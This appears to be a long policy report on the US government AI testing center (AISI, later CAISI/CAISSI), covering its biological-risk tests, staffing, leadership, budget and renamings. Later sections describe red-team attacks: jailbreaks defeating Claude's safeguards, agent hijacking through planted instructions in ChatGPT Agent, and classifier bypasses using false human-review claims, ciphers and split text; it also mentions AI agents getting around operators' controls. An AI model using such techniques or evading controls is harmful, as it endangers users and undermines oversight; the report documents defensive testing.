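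More basically, the questions were not about weapons. In the Claude report, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that the biological tests covered practical research and not help with "unequivocally risky activities". They also thought that once a model matches trained experts on multiple-choice questions, testers need other methods, such as laboratory trials. By that standard, Claude's result on the sequence questions called for a follow-up. The institute had no laboratory data for either model, and in the o1 report it said it was still uncertain how the model's biological abilities translated into real-world risk. Hong and colleagues did not start their laboratory trial until the following summer.

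The Claude test, unlike the o1 test, also included attacks on safeguards. Publicly available jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most of the cases the institute tried, and UK AISI, which also used private methods, found that it could routinely do the same. The institute took its harmful requests from a general collection called HarmBench, so this was not specifically a test of biological safeguards. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the biological and safeguard results together raised "alarming questions". The safeguard results justify more alarm than the biological ones, in which Claude beat the experts on one set of questions and only slightly. NIST cautioned that developers have other ways to prevent misuse besides a model's built-in safeguards.

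### Draft guidance for developers

The institute was also writing NIST AI 800-1, voluntary advice for developers on testing their own models. It released a first draft in July 2024 and, after comments from more than 70 experts, a second on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump took office. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft had a new appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The advice concerned marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do by other means.

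The biological appendix to US AISI's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) advised developers to rank possible misuse by three factors: how bad the harm would be, how much the model would add to what a particular attacker could already do, and how likely it was to remove the attacker's obstacles. For instance, a professional laboratory that can already make a known pathogen gains little from a chatbot, so that case would rank lower on the second factor. The institute thought models were more likely to help with technical obstacles, such as writing a laboratory procedure, than with practical ones, such as getting equipment.

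The institute recommended a higher standard for developers' tests than its own had met. It thought tasks easier than real misuse often had limited value, because leading models already matched experts on many of them. Laboratory work usually gave the most reliable evidence. Where the real task was too dangerous, a developer could substitute a safe one, such as making a harmless virus that poses similar technical difficulties.

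The institute suggested that developers who could not afford a laboratory compare a new model with an earlier one that had given people significant help in a laboratory trial. If the new model scored much lower on troubleshooting questions, the developer might conclude that its risk was manageable. This method requires that someone has already run the trial, and it offers little guidance on a model that scores higher than the earlier one, which is the case that matters most as models improve.

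For trials with people, the institute recommended groups large enough to rule out a worrying effect, time for participants to get used to the model, and several attempts at each task. It also recommended looking closely at the best performers, since a few exceptional novices may be a danger even if the average person improves little. The later trial by Hong and colleagues did not meet the recommendation on group size.

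The comment period on the draft ended on March 15, 2025, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), an article on an AI audit firm's website, called the draft an active initiative, but only as of August 2025, which is weak evidence that anyone is still working on it.

### The request for comment on biological AI models

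The institute's biological appendix covered chatbots and similar models. The institute called specialized biological AI models an important potential source of risk but thought that testing them required other methods. It had asked the public about those methods a few months earlier in NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), a request for comment published on October 4. It asked about models that analyze, predict or generate chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. Its examples included tools for designing proteins and viral vectors (viruses adapted to carry genes into cells) and platforms that run experiments on their own.

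The institute asked whether one testing method could work across such different tools or whether each kind needed its own. It also asked what new risks arise when a chatbot operates a specialized model, whether specialized models could weaken the screening of DNA orders, and which datasets could make those models more dangerous. The National Academies committee later made the concern about datasets central to its strategy. The contact for the notice was Stephanie Guerra, who has since moved to RAND.

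Responses to the institute's request for information (RFI) on the safety of chemical and biological AI were due by December 3, 2024. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024) is dated that day. The *RFI Response* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) referred the institute to CSET's new guide to the ways pathogens and toxins cause harm and what policymakers can do about each.

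The institute had said only that the answers "may inform" its approach to biosecurity evaluations. Neither joint test included a biological AI model, and six weeks after the deadline the institute left such models out of its biological appendix. It does not appear to have published an analysis of the answers or a test of any biological AI model before it became the center in June 2025.

### Effect on the releases

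No biological result from the institute is known to have delayed or changed a release. OpenAI released o1 on December 5. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published the same day, mentioned that the two institutes had tested a version of the model but did not include their results, which the public first saw 13 days later. The results for the upgraded Claude came out four weeks after its release.

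The companies may have made changes in private, since both had the findings before release and the institute had planned to suggest improvements. But the biological results gave them little reason to delay release, because both models mostly scored below the experts and about level with models already on sale. The testers also stated in both reports that their results did not indicate whether the model was safe or appropriate to release, so officials could not have cited either report as grounds for a delay.

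In September 2025, NIST (2025) credited the center's testing with improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, but these concerned the security of the companies' systems, not biology. Anthropic did add protections against help with biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4, but it described this as its own precautionary decision.

The institute got early access to two models, the number Biden's memorandum had called for, but Anthropic had released the first of them two days before Biden signed it. Its published work did not answer the memorandum's question about biological weapons. The institute and its partner agencies have not publicly reported any classified tests that did.

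The published biological testing was modest enough that a university could have repeated most of it once the models were released, since the questions were public and the software was free. The government could also test models before release and ask experts at NIH and Homeland Security for help, but both advantages depended on voluntary agreements and on keeping the right staff.

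## What happened to the institute's staff, leadership and money?

The Trump administration dismissed far fewer people at NIST in early 2025 than the first reports predicted, and according to the best available account, none of them were technical staff. The institute lost its director in February 2025 and has had a permanent director for only about three months since. Congress gives the center around $10 million a year. At the end of September 2026, none of its teams was hiring, including the one that works on chemistry and biology.

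### The cuts of early 2025

The administration began with probationary employees, who are usually in their first year of a federal job and are easier for agencies to dismiss than established staff. The institute was at particular risk because it was only 15 months old. Most of its staff were still on probation, according to Meyer's (2025) Fortune article, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*.

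In February, unnamed sources told reporters that NIST was preparing to cut 497 of its roughly 3,400 employees, or about 15%. Axios' report on the plan described the institute as "gutted". The cuts would have included 74 postdoctoral researchers and well over half of the staff handling the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing and research.

In March, Axios reported that NIST had dismissed 73 probationary staff, about 2% of its workforce. None were technical staff, and 42 worked in the CHIPS offices. At most 31 could therefore have come from the institute, and they would not have been the people who ran its tests. This count also came from unnamed sources, but it is better evidence than a plan because the dismissals had already happened.

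Much of the alarm about the institute dates from the weeks between the two reports. In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier (2025) wrote that Trump was "firing hundreds of AI experts". That number was too high even for the February plan, since many of the 497 were postdocs or worked on semiconductor subsidies. Frazier's argument about recruitment has held up better. He wrote that experts who had considered a government job might have second thoughts after seeing how little security it offered.

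The March figure covers only one round of dismissals. It excludes any staff who accepted the administration's offer of several months' pay to resign, or who left for other jobs, and there appears to be no public count of either group. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said the center had "experienced departures" as of November 2026 but gave no number.

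The size of the institute's staff loss is unknown. NIST does not appear to have released a headcount for the institute at any time, and its agency-wide totals do not show how many people the institute lost. In January 2025 NIST had 3,400 employees and about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdocs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. The employee count therefore left out about half the people working there and would not reflect a cut in guest researchers. NIST does not appear to have released a comparable total for 2026.

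### The biology specialists

The clearest known departure is Stephanie Guerra, who is now at RAND. She has a doctorate in cancer research and moved into policy shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, which led her to specialize in biosecurity. She said in an October 2026 interview with RAND that she had worked at the White House science office before joining NIST.

By her own account, she built up the government's capacity at NIST to evaluate AI models for national security in general, not only biology. Still, few people combine laboratory training, White House experience and practice in testing AI models, and the institute lost one of them. Nothing public appears to connect her move to the March dismissals.

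Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, was its best-known technical expert still in post in summer 2026. He once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (CAISI was the center's acronym at the time) described the center as small but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But Christiano's field is AI, and public sources name almost none of the center's biologists.

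In a NIST job notice, the center sought a *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* to design and run tests of chatbots and similar systems as part of an existing chemical and biological security team. NIST also advertised for a scientist to evaluate biological AI models, a kind of model that the institute had asked the public about but apparently never tested. That person would adapt the models for testing, collect datasets with known correct answers and work out how certain the results were. Candidates needed research experience with biological AI models and an understanding of their security implications. For the senior grade, one example NIST gave of the expected skill was having created a widely used benchmark or model.

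Both notices referred to a "severe shortage of candidates", which is part of the justification for direct hiring. Direct hiring lets NIST appoint a qualified applicant without first rating and ranking everyone who applied. The shortage applies to whole occupations, so it does not show that biologists had refused to work for the center.

The center was recruiting after the cuts, though the notices do not show whether NIST filled either post. Both notices used the center's new name, so they date from after June 2025. NIST also advertised an AI evaluation job from December 4 to December 29, 2025, with a salary between $120,579 and $195,200. In NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the center invited AI experts to apply for federal jobs or come as guest researchers.

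By September 30, 2026, the center had stopped recruiting. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the center's newest initials, describes six small teams and marks all of them "not hiring at this time". The chemistry and biology team's work includes testing how well models predict and design biological molecules, building benchmarks and judging what the results mean for national security. NIST gave no reason for the halt. The center may have filled its posts or run out of money for more. The team's listing is good evidence that the center still employs people for this work, but it doesn't show how many there are or what they have finished.

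The terms of employment may also make recruiting harder. NIST warned applicants for the biological-model post that they might have to serve a one-year trial period, then lose the job unless they received written certification that keeping them served the public interest. Probation had made new staff easy to dismiss in 2025, but the trial period makes dismissal the default. Scientists who can build biological AI models have other options, and Frazier cited a former White House technology official who said that private AI companies were already drawing experts away with much higher pay.

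### The directors

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, announced her departure in early February 2025, before the reports of layoffs. In a farewell post quoted by Meyer, she wrote that no other group in the government could match the institute's technical skill or subject expertise. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, the institute's parent agency, had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private body. Both the institute and NIST therefore lacked permanent leaders when the administration began planning cuts.

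The institute appears to have had no permanent director for the next 14 months, during which it became the center. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic. He was out within days, too soon to affect the center's testing. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an article on the conservative news site the Daily Signal, the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. Transformer reported instead that the White House removed him four days into the job.

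No official appears to have explained the decision on the record. A Commerce official whom Mitchell did not name thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Washington Post reported, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, that the White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in an open dispute with the company, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. The Post's explanation is consistent with that dispute but remains unconfirmed.

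If this account is right, the episode matters beyond one appointment, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at the companies that build them. An administration that rejects candidates because of a past employer has fewer experts to choose from, and those who remain may wonder whether their work history will count against them.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and held several posts at the Office of Naval Research, according to the ExecutiveGov article *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). He then spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, and was advising the deputy commerce secretary when he got the job. A Commerce spokesman praised the "scientific leadership" Fall would bring to evaluating frontier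 models.

Fall resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation on July 20, 2026, and gave no public reason, according to Quartz (2026). An unnamed Commerce official told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, and that Arvind Raman, NIST's new director, had spent several weeks reviewing candidates to succeed Fall. However, the April statement had introduced Fall as the center's "next Director" without mentioning a limited term. Raman had taken office only on June 30, so a search of several weeks must have begun almost as soon as he arrived. This timing is consistent with either a temporary appointment or a decision in early summer to replace Fall.

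In a letter dated August 13, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify what Khanna described as the White House's abrupt removal of both directors (Khanna, 2026). Press accounts of Burns's exit support that description. The evidence that Fall was removed is much weaker, and Khanna wrote earlier in the same letter that Fall had resigned.

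Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has led the center as acting director since Fall left, while also running NIST. In July the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but on November 8, nearly 16 weeks after Fall's resignation, the Associated Press reported that the center still had none. The center normally reports to NIST's director, so Raman is currently his own supervisor. The center's officials have also been asked to report informally to a White House office.

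The vacancy hurts the center more than it would an office that can issue orders, because the center has to persuade companies to hand over their models and other agencies to lend their specialists. A director who is new, temporary or busy elsewhere has less time to build those relationships. Fall did some of this work himself. According to Transformer, he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials when the White House was deciding what to do about Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. No public evidence shows that the lack of a director delayed a biological test.

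### The budget

The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer put the 2026 figure at about $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the government uses to upgrade its computer systems. The rest came from Congress's regular spending bills, so the increase is temporary.

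Two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, have proposed more money for the center. Their draft Great American AI Act would authorize up to $100 million, but the center would receive money only if Congress also appropriated it in a separate bill. Obernolte and Trahan had not formally introduced the act by summer 2026, and most Democrats thought its provision overriding state AI laws went too far. The two have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

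A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, got further. The House Science Committee worked through its text in the last week of June 2026. Two unnamed sources told Transformer that lawmakers wanted to bring its funding for the center closer to $100 million, but committees cannot raise an agency's funding in a bill above a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. The bill would provide that amount and write the center's duties into law. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, expected the extra money to let the center do much the same work "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

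OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, the Associated Press reported. The center tests OpenAI's models, and a company that wanted weak scrutiny would have little reason to make this request. But the request could also serve OpenAI's interests, because the center can't order it to do anything and a company may prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator.

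Other proposals assume that even a larger center would be too small. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, argued in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the work. It proposed that the Commerce Department sponsor a new research center, funded by the government but run by an outside organization, with the existing center contributing its expertise.

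The budget also sets a rough limit on staff. At the salaries NIST advertised in December 2025, $10 million would pay for 51 to 83 people if the center spent it on nothing else. The number it can afford must be lower because it also pays for benefits and computing. Experts on loan from other agencies may add to the total without drawing on its budget.

The 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost the equivalent of nearly a fifth of the center's $10 million annual appropriation. Running two such trials a year, as METR's researcher proposed, would cost $3.8 million. The center also has six teams to support and 17 assignments from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, so it could hardly fund the trials without giving up much of its other work.

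### Did the center lose its capacity for biological testing?

In February 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, the head of the Center for AI Policy, warned that the reported cuts would cost the country "the eyes and ears we need" to detect nuclear and biological risks from AI. He told Meyer that they would save a trivial amount and do immense harm to national security. The cuts had not yet happened when he spoke, and the March dismissals spared the technical staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation later recruited for biological testing and now has a team for it. Guerra's departure was a loss, but it is weak evidence that the center can no longer test models.

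A small team can also accomplish a lot when the developer provides the model. The company has already paid for the training, which is by far the greatest expense, and the testers need only access and a good set of tests. The institute relied on developers to provide models in 2024, and it also borrowed its biology questions and some of its specialists. Transformer cites two unnamed sources who said that the center continues to test frontier models as it did under Biden. They did not distinguish biological tests from other kinds, so their account is better evidence that the center still tests models in general than that it still tests them for biological risk.

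The argument is weaker for other kinds of tests. Free access to a model does not pay for laboratory space, participants or months of supervision, so a small team cannot run the novice trials that come closest to measuring uplift. Many biological AI models come from academic groups that have no agreement with the center and no staff to help a government tester. The center has to get those models working itself, which takes far more specialized labor than testing chatbots on exam questions, so it advertised for a scientist who could adapt them.

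Small teams are also vulnerable to departures. If one person designs the biological tests, knows the relevant officials at other agencies and understands which results would be alarming, that person's resignation can set the work back by months. Borrowed experts help only as long as their own agencies can spare them. NIST's job advertisements were a sensible response, but by September 2026 the center was no longer hiring in any field and had no permanent director, who would normally make the case for more staff.

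The staff cuts therefore do little to explain the center's limits in biology. The center probably kept the people it needed to test chatbots with question sets and computer-based tasks. It never had the money for regular laboratory trials, even under Biden.

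## What did the two changes of name alter?

The center kept its written duty to test AI models for biological risks through both changes of name. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he added work on foreign AI systems and foreign regulation to its duties and left out several other harms. Its listed duties stayed the same when it took its current name in autumn 2026, after Trump told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

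### Lutnick's statement of June 2025

In May 2024, under Biden, the Commerce Department published a strategic vision for the institute, based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The Trump administration did not share this emphasis. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in early 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the law firm Steptoe. Even so, the institute's new name nearly kept the word "safety". Five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the name in its title, citing two sources. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, which left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged.

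Lutnick announced the final name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on June 3, 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had only offered voluntary advice and signed voluntary agreements, so the renaming removed no binding rules. The next day, Paulo Carvão (2025), who writes on AI policy at Harvard, called the language somewhat contradictory because Lutnick had also promised to hold AI systems to national security standards.

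Lutnick then listed six duties for the center. The table compares them with the institute's work in 2024, mostly as described in Biden's October memorandum.

| Subject | The institute in 2024 | The center from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with developers | Main point of contact for voluntary testing | The same, for testing and joint research |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Test frontier models for both risks | Lead unclassified tests for both risks |
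| Timing of tests | Before and after release | Not specified |
| AI systems that act on their own | Test for this risk | Not mentioned |
| Guidance | Publish guidance on measuring dangerous capabilities | Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards |
| Reporting | Send results to the national security adviser and report to the president every year | Not mentioned |
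| Foreign AI systems | Not among its main tasks | Assess adversaries' systems and look for hidden malicious behavior |
| Other countries | Work with partner institutes on AI safety | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation |

Lutnick wrote that the center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" is hard to apply to biology, because nobody can safely demonstrate the worst case and the largest trial with novices was inconclusive. Lutnick named biosecurity as an example, so a skeptical official would struggle to argue that the risk does not qualify. A focus on demonstrable risks is harder to reconcile with the National Academies' strategy of watching for warning signs before any model can do harm.

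Lutnick also put the center in charge of only unclassified tests. The tests closest to real weapons work are likely to be classified, and he did not say who would lead those. He told the center to work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and evaluations.

Lutnick's list does not mention testing before release, so CAISI could have met it by testing only public models. But in May 2026, CAISI announced that it had renegotiated its existing agreements with developers to reflect his directives. The renegotiated agreements still provided for testing before release, and they also allowed testing in classified settings.

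Lutnick's statement did not cancel Biden's memorandum, so the two administrations' instructions overlapped for a time. Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum in June 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The rescission settled the doubt about whether the memorandum was still in force. It also removed the original basis for two duties that Lutnick had left out, publishing guidance on dangerous capabilities and reporting to the president every year.

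Two of the center's six duties are new work on foreign AI. The center is to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track how widely people adopt foreign systems, and look for backdoors, which are hidden features that let an outsider control or misuse a system. Some of this could help biosecurity, since Chinese companies also release open-weight models, whose safeguards are easy to remove. But the center could meet the duty to compare systems by testing American and Chinese models only on writing software, and it has one small staff for all of its work.

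The duty to oppose foreign regulation is a bigger change. The institute had tested models jointly with UK AISI, whereas the center is to protect American technology from burdensome foreign rules. Lutnick did not define "burdensome". If another country required biological tests before release, the center might have to argue against the kind of test it carries out voluntarily at home.

### Other harms and the research consortium

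NIST had begun to drop work on other harms before the renaming. The companies, universities and other organizations in the institute's research consortium, eventually about 280 of them, each signed an agreement with NIST. In March 2025 NIST issued a new version of that agreement, according to a WIRED report republished by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It also removed a reference to developing tools for authenticating content, tracking its origin and labeling synthetic material, and added a request to prioritize "reducing ideological bias".

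None of these deletions concerned biology, but the consortium's biological work stopped anyway. On May 29, 2026, NIST announced that it was "restarting" the consortium's Chemical and Biological Security Task Group, which shares methods for measuring AI in those fields. NIST did not say when or why the group had stopped. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* pointed out that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so outsiders can't easily find out. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a member, took part in a consortium meeting at the end of 2024, which suggests that the break came later.

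In the same announcement, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, gave it a new focus on innovation and AI adoption, and asked existing members to sign an amendment. Some work on other harms continued in a narrower form. One task group works with IARPA, the research agency of the intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning in language models. It aims to let intelligence analysts use the models with confidence.

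### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a set of nonbinding policy goals according to McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*. The plan gave the center the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), these include chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as new kinds of security vulnerability. The list covers more weapons than Lutnick's and includes nuclear risk, which Biden had left to the Energy Department.

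Melissa Hopkins reviewed the plan's biological provisions in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier systems with their developers and other agencies that have expertise in biological risks. It also builds and updates tests with national security agencies and research institutions, a task the White House listed under both biosecurity and frontier models. The White House also asked CAISI, the Energy and Defense Departments and the intelligence agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. Hopkins wanted the recruits to include people trained in both biology and AI, because generalists would struggle to design biological tests.

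None of the testing provisions in the guide includes funding or a deadline. The closest thing to a schedule is a recommendation that the center hold meetings on evaluation for federal agencies and researchers at least twice a year.

The White House was stricter about DNA orders than about AI testing. It recommended that every institution with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it wanted enforcement rather than voluntary declarations. It also asked its science office to help suppliers share data, because a buyer can hide a dangerous sequence by splitting it into pieces and ordering them from different companies. It did not recommend requiring AI developers to submit to tests.

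Hopkins welcomed the testing provisions, most of which her own center had asked for, but she thought the government center should be selective. AI companies already run many biological tests, and if the government center tried to copy them, it would spend its money on lesser dangers. She proposed that it start with the worst outcomes, pandemics first, work out which abilities could lead to them, and then write tests for those abilities. This is sensible advice for an office with so small a budget, but a center that tests only for pandemics could miss a model that helps someone make a toxin. The National Academies thought available biological AI models could already design toxins.

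The provision on frontier systems does not clearly cover biological AI models. Hopkins argued that a few of them deserve the center's attention even though they are much smaller than frontier models. In her account, chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could make a weapon, while some biological models could also increase the harm it does, for example by designing a pathogen that evades existing vaccines and treatments. The largest biological model at the time, Evo 2, has 40 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Hopkins wanted the center to choose models by criteria that included their training data and how general they are, then offer to test them under voluntary agreements with their developers. The center later advertised for a scientist to evaluate biological AI models, which fits this advice, but the plan did not require it.

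The plan also favored producing more biological data. The White House wanted to explore sequencing the genomes of living things on federal lands, partly to train future biological models. Hopkins recommended exceptions or secure storage for data on pathogens that could cause epidemics, and wanted the center to identify dangerous datasets. The plan did not give the center that job, although the National Academies had wanted officials to watch for new datasets. Its testing provisions also do not specify what officials should do when a test result is worrying. Hopkins separately recommended that they connect the testing to ways of reducing the risk.

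### Did the center's mission continue?

Observers disagreed about the renaming from the start. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie quoted Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called it a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carson saw bipartisan support behind it, but said lawmakers still had to give the center enough resources and authority. A month later, in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

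The documents mostly support Carson on biological testing. The institute had little authority to lose, and Lutnick still named biosecurity and chemical weapons as part of the center's work, kept the voluntary agreements, and left the center inside NIST. The White House then gave the center the lead on a broader set of weapons risks.

Carvão and his co-authors are right about much of the rest. Fairness and content labeling disappeared from the consortium agreement, and the center took on the job of resisting foreign rules. Their claim about long-term risks has held up less well. The Action Plan recommended research on keeping AI systems under human control and on understanding how they work. Steptoe observed that AI safety experts would recognize these ideas, now linked to national security. In autumn 2026 the center, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency published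 ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov. Lutnick had left this kind of risk off his list a year earlier.

The point about accountability matters most for biology. Lutnick's list leaves out the reports that Biden wanted sent to the White House, and the Action Plan's testing provisions do not restore them. The center could run one biological test a year, keep the result to itself and still comply with its written duties.

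### From artificial to super intelligence

On September 22, 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits.

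The order does not mention the center. Replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation, but the Commerce Department's office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which puts innovation ahead of standards. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties as Lutnick's statement, with "SI" in place of "AI", and still includes biosecurity among the demonstrable risks. The only other change is that the center now works with "NIST staff" instead of the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. Hopkins had already used the phrase "NIST staff" in her 2025 guide, so that edit appears to predate the order.

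Trump also left the center's agreements with developers alone. The text of his order, printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, exempts existing contracts and earlier presidential actions from rewording. It defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so the center can test the same models as before. The center continued its technical work under the new vocabulary. On November 24, 2026, it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) that it was seeking public comment on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

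The definition could still change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems. If Congress adopted a definition based on powerful general-purpose models, it might leave out biological AI models. The existing definition, which is broad enough to include them, stands until Congress or the president replaces it.

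The administration was also planning to change who runs the center. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 12, 2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An unnamed White House official cited problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department. The move would bring the center's leaders closer to the people who make AI policy without requiring any change to the center's written duties.

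## What biological testing has been done since the 2025 cuts?

The government has continued to test AI models for biological risk since February 2025, but most of the public evidence comes from the companies that built the models. OpenAI reported that the institute tested o3 before its release in April 2025, and that the center tested GPT-5.5 before its release a year later. The center's own publications mostly cover how well Chinese models write software or hack into it. One from July 2026 includes a biological test of how readily a Chinese model answers sensitive questions.

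### What OpenAI and Anthropic described in September 2025

On September 12, 2025, both companies published accounts of about a year of work with the center and UK AISI. OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) that for more than a year the center had evaluated its models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and other areas relevant to national security. It did not name any model the center had tested for biology or give any biological results. Because that period goes back to the August 2024 agreement and includes the o1 test, OpenAI's statement alone does not prove that biological testing continued after the cuts.

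OpenAI's detailed example of the center's work was about security. The center had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and uses software on a person's behalf, and later attacked the released version. Its testers found two previously unknown flaws but at first thought no attacker could use them. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

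UK AISI carried out the attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards, starting in May 2025 and continuing through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI did not credit the center with any part of them. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* treated the two companies' posts as a sign that some safety work was continuing in both countries, despite experts' worries that governments were giving it a lower priority. The posts are much stronger evidence of continued work on biological safeguards in Britain than in the United States.

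Anthropic gave the center more credit, but shared it between the center and UK AISI. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both bodies tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The testers got past early versions by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the content. They also wrote harmful requests in cipher and split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. One attack was a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different harmful requests. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards, because patching that one attack would have left similar attacks open.

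Here a government test clearly led a developer to strengthen its protections, unlike any of the biological results published in 2024. The testing probably covered biology, since Anthropic had released Opus 4 with added protections against help with biological weapons. But Anthropic did not mention biology in its account, even when it listed governments' areas of special expertise, which it gave as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modeling. It also credited the attacks to "government red-teamers" as a group, so outsiders can't tell which ones the Americans devised.

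Anthropic also gave the testers versions of its models without any protections, partly so that they could measure what the models could do. This gave the center the kind of access that a serious biological test requires, whether or not it ran one. Two weeks later, CAISI (2025) described its scientists as experts in machine learning and cybersecurity. It may have left out its biologists because it was writing about security.

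### The tests of o3 and GPT-5.5

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, OpenAI wrote that it had given the US AI Safety Institute early versions of o3 and the final candidates for launch, to evaluate their cyber and biological capabilities. o3 came out a few weeks after NIST's dismissals of March 2025, so the safety institute was testing models for biology at about the time of the cuts. This supports the reports that its technical staff had kept their jobs.

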